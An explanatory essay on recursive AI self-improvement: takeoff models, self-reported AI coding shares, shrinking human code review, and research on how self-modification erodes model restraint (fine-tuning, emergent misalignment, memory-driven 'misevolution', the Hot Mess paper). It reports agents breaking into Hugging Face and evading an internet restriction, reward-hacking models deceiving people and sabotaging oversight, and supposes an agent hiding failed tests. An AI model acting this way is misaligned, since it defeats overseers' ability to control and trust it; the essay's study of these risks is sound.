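The debate about takeoff speed is mostly about whether each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a jump in ability on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he framed the question in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves by using its gains to look for more. He pointed to human evolution, in which brains became several times larger without any sign that natural selection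 needed ever more time for each gain. But natural selection also discards failures on a vast scale, and a single agent can't do that with itself.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* replies that feedback often returns less than it costs. If a company spends $5 million on a process that saves $300,000 a year, it needs more than 16 years to recover the money, and the savings can't pay for ever-faster research.

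Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a formula that shows where verification enters this debate:

R = χa/σ

Here, *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives evaluation and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

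Verification lowers χ if it rejects good changes or can't get through them all. Suppose a/σ is 1.5. If everything survives, R is 1.5 and improvements amplify one another, but if only 60 per cent survives, R is 0.9 and they don't. Verification also makes each cycle longer. This leaves R unchanged but limits how quickly the effects can grow, since they can't multiply by more than R per cycle however much research goes on at once. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, they can grow by a factor of at most 1.5², or 2.25, in a year. Three more months of testing per cycle would reduce that to about 1.7. Skipping the tests might not help, because a damaged successor would pass on less of the benefit.

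Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose each of two similar laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gets another 0.4 from the other's. The combined figure is 1.1, so improvements amplify as they pass between them. One laboratory's caution may therefore do little to slow the field if that laboratory is a small part of a larger network. Faults could also spread between laboratories if they adopt each other's methods without retesting them.

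### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration, in which it keeps speeding up without more staff or computing power. They cite earlier studies, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), as evidence that accumulated knowledge alone has not been enough to produce this in software. The additional acceleration needed would have to come from AI doing research.

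Their condition multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- The first is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They put it at about 1, because both have been roughly tripling each year.
- The second is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.
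- The third is how strongly better algorithms raise the index, which they put at about 6.5.

The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each point must add at least 15 per cent to research productivity. To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, over a period when Claude models gained 16 points. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point added about 9 per cent.

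The average gain of 9 per cent per point is below the threshold, and the researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If time spent checking and repairing Claude's work cut that gain to twofold, each point would have added only about 4 per cent. But the 9 per cent is averaged over more than a year, and they believe the effect of each point has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than the researchers assumed, while algorithms improve at the old rate, each unit of effort yields less and the threshold is higher.

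Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is very loose. They considered several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### What Anthropic reports about itself

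Anthropic has published much of the available evidence about AI's part in building AI, and nearly all of it is self-reported. The company says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

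*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a later figure from Anthropic that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in a risk report that August, Anthropic called its AI research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Amdahl's law shows how both claims could be true. If writing code became eight times faster and nothing else changed, research as a whole would be less than twice as fast if writing code had taken up less than about 57 per cent of the time. The rest includes choosing experiments and waiting for computers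 to run them as well as verification, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much verification slows research.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. This makes it a useful addition to human review, but if it replaced human reviewers, it could miss many of the faults they now catch.

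### A company that could not review everything

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides outside evidence of what happens when production outpaces review. The paper examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer merged. The company shared its records but took no part in the analysis. By April 2026, the total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

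The company handled the extra work mostly by changing who did the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

After the first human review, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to merge than comparable ones. But the company did not limit production to the pace of its reviewers, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. This suggests that thinner human review caused no sudden drop in quality. The evidence is weaker on slow damage, because He and colleagues note that their measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain. The company also sells ordinary business software, where a fault doesn't impair the system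 that will be used to find later faults.

Some companies go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid human review of code. Others argue that people must remain accountable at every step.

Bodkin and colleagues found that as output rose in leading open-source AI projects, the number of human review comments per line of code fell there too. They propose deliberately restoring the delay that human review imposed. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI, and work on it would stop if they couldn't. Repeated failures would lead to the rollback of affected releases. The case for such a delay is strongest for changes to how models are trained, because a flaw in a trained model may be hard to detect,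 and removing it can require retraining the model.

### Pauses for other reasons

The best-known pauses at AI companies in 2026 were mostly about safety and security, not lost competence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported another pause at OpenAI after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access.

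The companies paused because they were worried about what capable systems might do, not because an upgrade had made the systems worse at their work. Counting these pauses as evidence of the risk to competence would therefore overstate how much that risk slows recursive self-improvement. The faulty Claude updates of 2025 and 2026 are better examples of lost competence.

### Date, speed or ceiling

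A few weeks of extra testing before each release would mainly delay when AI reaches a given level. If reaching that level takes six more releases, and each needs an extra month of testing, the delay is half a year. If the feedback is strong enough to amplify improvements, longer cycles also limit how quickly improvements can build on one another. Slow-acting damage matters most in that case, because shortening the tests may only make the agent throw away more work later.

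Verification could also end a takeoff earlier. In one version of Burtsev's model, 0 stands for today's capability, 1 for the limit of current research methods and x for the level reached so far. Improvements amplify one another while χa exceeds σ, which equals 2/(1 − x). If χa is 4, the amplification lasts until capability is halfway to the limit. If verification removes a quarter of the benefit, χa falls to 3 and the amplification stops a third of the way there. If it removes half, χa falls to 2 and the amplification never begins. In each case progress continues towards the same limit, but more slowly.

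The risk of damage would lower the ceiling itself only if an agent reached a point where it could not confirm any of the remaining improvements and refused to make unconfirmed changes. It might be unable to confirm them because the gains were too small to measure or the possible harm too slow to appear. An agent that accepted unconfirmed changes could go further, but it might lose more to hidden damage than it gained.

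## Do self-inflicted errors make an AI safer or more dangerous?

Self-inflicted errors make an AI safer if they mainly reduce its ability to act, and more dangerous if they mainly reduce its restraint or its judgement about consequences. In experiments, restraint has often weakened while ability held up. The harm also depends on how soon somebody notices the error and on what the AI controls.

### Four kinds of damage

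Suppose the depot planner also sets drivers' shifts, and refuses any manager's request for a shift longer than the law allows. An error could damage any of four things.

| What the error damages | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | It can no longer find workable routes | Less able to do harm, though people who depend on it may suffer |
| Judgement about consequences | It plans fast routes but ignores ice | More likely to do harm by accident |
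| Restraint | It schedules the illegal shift | More likely to do harm that it used to refuse to do |
| Self-monitoring | It stops reporting near misses | Harder to supervise, so other damage lasts longer |

The chance that a harmful request leads to harm is the chance that the agent agrees to it times the chance that it then succeeds. If an error halves the agent's success rate but makes it ten times as likely to agree, harm becomes five times as likely.

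### Losing power or losing caution

One argument that self-inflicted errors make an AI safer is that a system loses power when it breaks itself. This assumes the damage impairs the abilities the system would need to do harm.

Early failures may also warn the people in charge. This helps only if the failures are visible, they happen while the stakes are low, and people look for the cause instead of just correcting the symptom.

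Finally, an agent that knows it might damage itself has a reason to accept outside checks, since an outsider is less likely to share its blind spots. But this reason holds only if the agent expects the outsider to repair its abilities without changing its goals. An agent that expects a failed test to bring new restrictions may prefer to test in private and report only the successes, which would also deprive people of the early warnings that failures provide.

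Copying makes errors more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 depots use planners that each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in the first snow of winter. About ten fail, and neighbouring depots can cover for them. If all 1,000 run copies of one planner with a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault, the average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 1 per cent chance that every depot fails on the same day.

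The most serious worry is that an error will remove an agent's caution and leave its ability intact. Experimental evidence on this comes mostly from language models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 requests that the developers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got a 5.

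| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The models still did well on harmless tasks. When the researchers mixed 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8 to 22.1 per cent, still four times its original level. Training for longer did not always make the models more harmful, probably because it also reduced their ability to answer harmful requests.

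These models are old, and harmless data doesn't always have this effect. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, and they can also worsen other kinds of forgetting. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight newer models on well-behaved answers as a control for another experiment and found almost no increase in misbehaviour.

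Self-training is closer to what a self-modifying agent would do. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. All of them became less safe, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. In two models followed through 200 steps of self-training, safety declined gradually. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites, so the damage affected its judgement as well as its restraint.

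### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training on bad answers can weaken a model's refusals and also change its behavior on unrelated topics. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), such models praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause it.

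In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and also produced it by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

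An agent could do this to itself by mistake. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the models again became broadly misaligned. If an agent's own grader failed in this way, a loss of competence could turn into something close to goal drift. But a grader that consistently prefers wrong answers is an extreme fault. In a more realistic experiment, models that learned to exploit weaknesses in real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, which would make them harder to supervise.

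Domingues and colleagues measured how much ability models lose when this happens. They trained their eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. Their score is

(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before training and r′ is the rate afterwards. A model that goes from 20 to 44 per cent scores 0.3, because it has used up 24 of the 80 points by which it could get worse.

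Llama 3.3 70B scored an average of 0.31, while its average on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions fell by only 1.7 points. Ministral 3 14B had the highest score, 0.57, but it also lost 6.7 points of ability, which may explain part of its misbehaviour. The two newest models scored 0.08 and almost zero, though the training method may have reached too little of the second model's network to change its behaviour.

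The ability tests missed some of the damage. In six of the eight models, the share of coherent answers fell by 11 to 27 points. These models had become less reliable as well as less restrained. The misbehaviour scores cover only the coherent answers.

Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made models less aligned in all four model families tested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect, but it was highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. The paper also casts doubt on how easy the damage is to repair. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless examples. The *Mirage* experiments at first showed a similarly quick recovery, but much of it depended on the length of the training answers.

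### Lost restraint without new weights

An agent can also lose restraint by changing its memory or the code around its model. Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's efforts to improve itself have unintended and harmful results.

In one experiment, a coding agent repaired software for three rounds and kept notes on the strategies it had used. With these notes available, it refused 54.4 per cent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 per cent, and the share of requests that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The agent failed on about 55 per cent of the requests it didn't refuse, but it would have had to fail on nearly 99 per cent of them to produce harmful code no more often than before.

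Memory could also damage judgement. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and how well people had rated them. On average, the models chose 72 per cent of the time to take an action that had earned good ratings but harmed someone's interests. They never did so without the records. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply.

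This kind of damage can appear suddenly. In a 100-round customer service simulation, an agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earned good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. If several agents shared a memory, one such lesson could affect them all.

Another system improved its workflow for solving programming problems. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the success rate of those requests rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The new workflow produced three answers and combined them or chose among them. It tended to favour the most detailed answer, which is often sensible for ordinary programming but can mean choosing the most dangerous answer to a harmful request. An upgrade can therefore work as intended and still make a system less likely to refuse harmful requests.

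Shao and colleagues also found that agents often made insecure tools and reused them where security mattered, with an average failure rate of 65.5 per cent across eight models. They gave agents popular software projects with hidden malicious code, and even the best model rejected only 7.3 per cent of them. Both experiments show that the agents judged tools poorly, but not that self-modification was the cause, because there was no earlier version to compare them with.

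Simple instructions helped in most of these experiments but did not fully solve the problem. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Asking another agent to assess a project's safety before using it raised its rejection rate for malicious projects from 7.3 to 69 per cent.

Most of these tests measure how an agent responds to a harmful request, so they are better evidence that a damaged agent would help someone else do harm than that it would set out to do harm itself.

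### Consistent and incoherent errors

An agent that does harm without being asked might be pursuing the wrong goal, or it might be acting erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure becomes more common as tasks get longer. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

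Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it runs from 0 (every error is the same) to 1 (the errors follow no pattern).

Suppose a journey takes 40 minutes. A planner that always predicts 50 has a squared error of 100, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A planner that predicts 30 half the time and 50 the other half also has an average squared error of 100, but its average prediction is right, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a probability-based version of the measure.

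The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. In each case, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the extra thought that harder questions need doesn't fully explain the pattern.

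Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In an artificial task, small networks learned to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause occasional industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal, unless its training rewarded that goal.

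### Objections to the measure

RobertM's critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that the share of error due to variance does not measure how large the errors are. Suppose a model's total error falls from 100 to 10 while its incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Its variance has fallen from 20 to 5 and its bias² from 80 to 5, so it is much more reliable in both respects. A very capable system with few errors could be highly "incoherent" by this measure and still pursue a harmful goal effectively. In a reply, the research team agreed that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied about superintelligence.

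RobertM also argues that a consistent error may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. Self-inflicted damage often causes consistent errors. The depot planner, for example, skips routes with long first legs every time, so its error is all bias, but it has no goal of avoiding them. Low incoherence is therefore not evidence of goal drift.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that links longer reasoning to greater incoherence. On some questions, a short argument may be able to support only a few answers, while a long one could support many. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. The link is still useful for predicting errors, but it may not show that long reasoning causes them.

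Hägele and colleagues also tested models as their developers released them, and nobody had asked those models to modify themselves. It is still unknown whether an agent's own changes mostly add bias or variance.

### Why an accident can be as bad as a plan

An agent with a plan adapts when somebody gets in its way. If it wants money and the bank blocks one transfer, it looks for another way to get the money. An incoherent failure is more like an industrial accident, because the next action doesn't build on the last and the system doesn't try to protect its mistake. Once people notice an incoherent failure, it should usually be easier to stop than a planned one.

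An AI that makes random errors can be harder to predict, because the same test may give a different result next time. The damage depends on what the system controls. In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. Averaging many answers reduces random errors, but this doesn't work for actions that an agent can't undo.

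Small risks also add up over many actions, as they do over many upgrades. If an AI takes 10,000 actions a day, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is about 97 per cent.

### When each answer holds

Self-inflicted errors make an AI safer when they reduce its chance of succeeding at something harmful by more than they increase its chance of trying, and when people notice them before the system controls anything important. An agent that ruins its own planning in an isolated trial meets both conditions. It also has little reason to hide the result if a failed test leads only to a repair.

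Self-inflicted errors make an AI more dangerous when they damage its restraint or judgement but leave its ability intact. The damaged version will then pass ordinary performance tests. Later upgrades that improve its ability will increase the danger, because the agent will be better at doing things it no longer refuses to do. The danger is greater still if there are many identical copies of the agent or if it can take actions that can't be undone.

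The answer also depends on what the AI was like before the error. If it already had harmful goals, people would benefit from almost any loss of general ability, and even from poor self-monitoring if it led the AI to keep changes that weakened it. But poor self-monitoring could also keep a well-behaved AI from noticing that it had lost its restraint.
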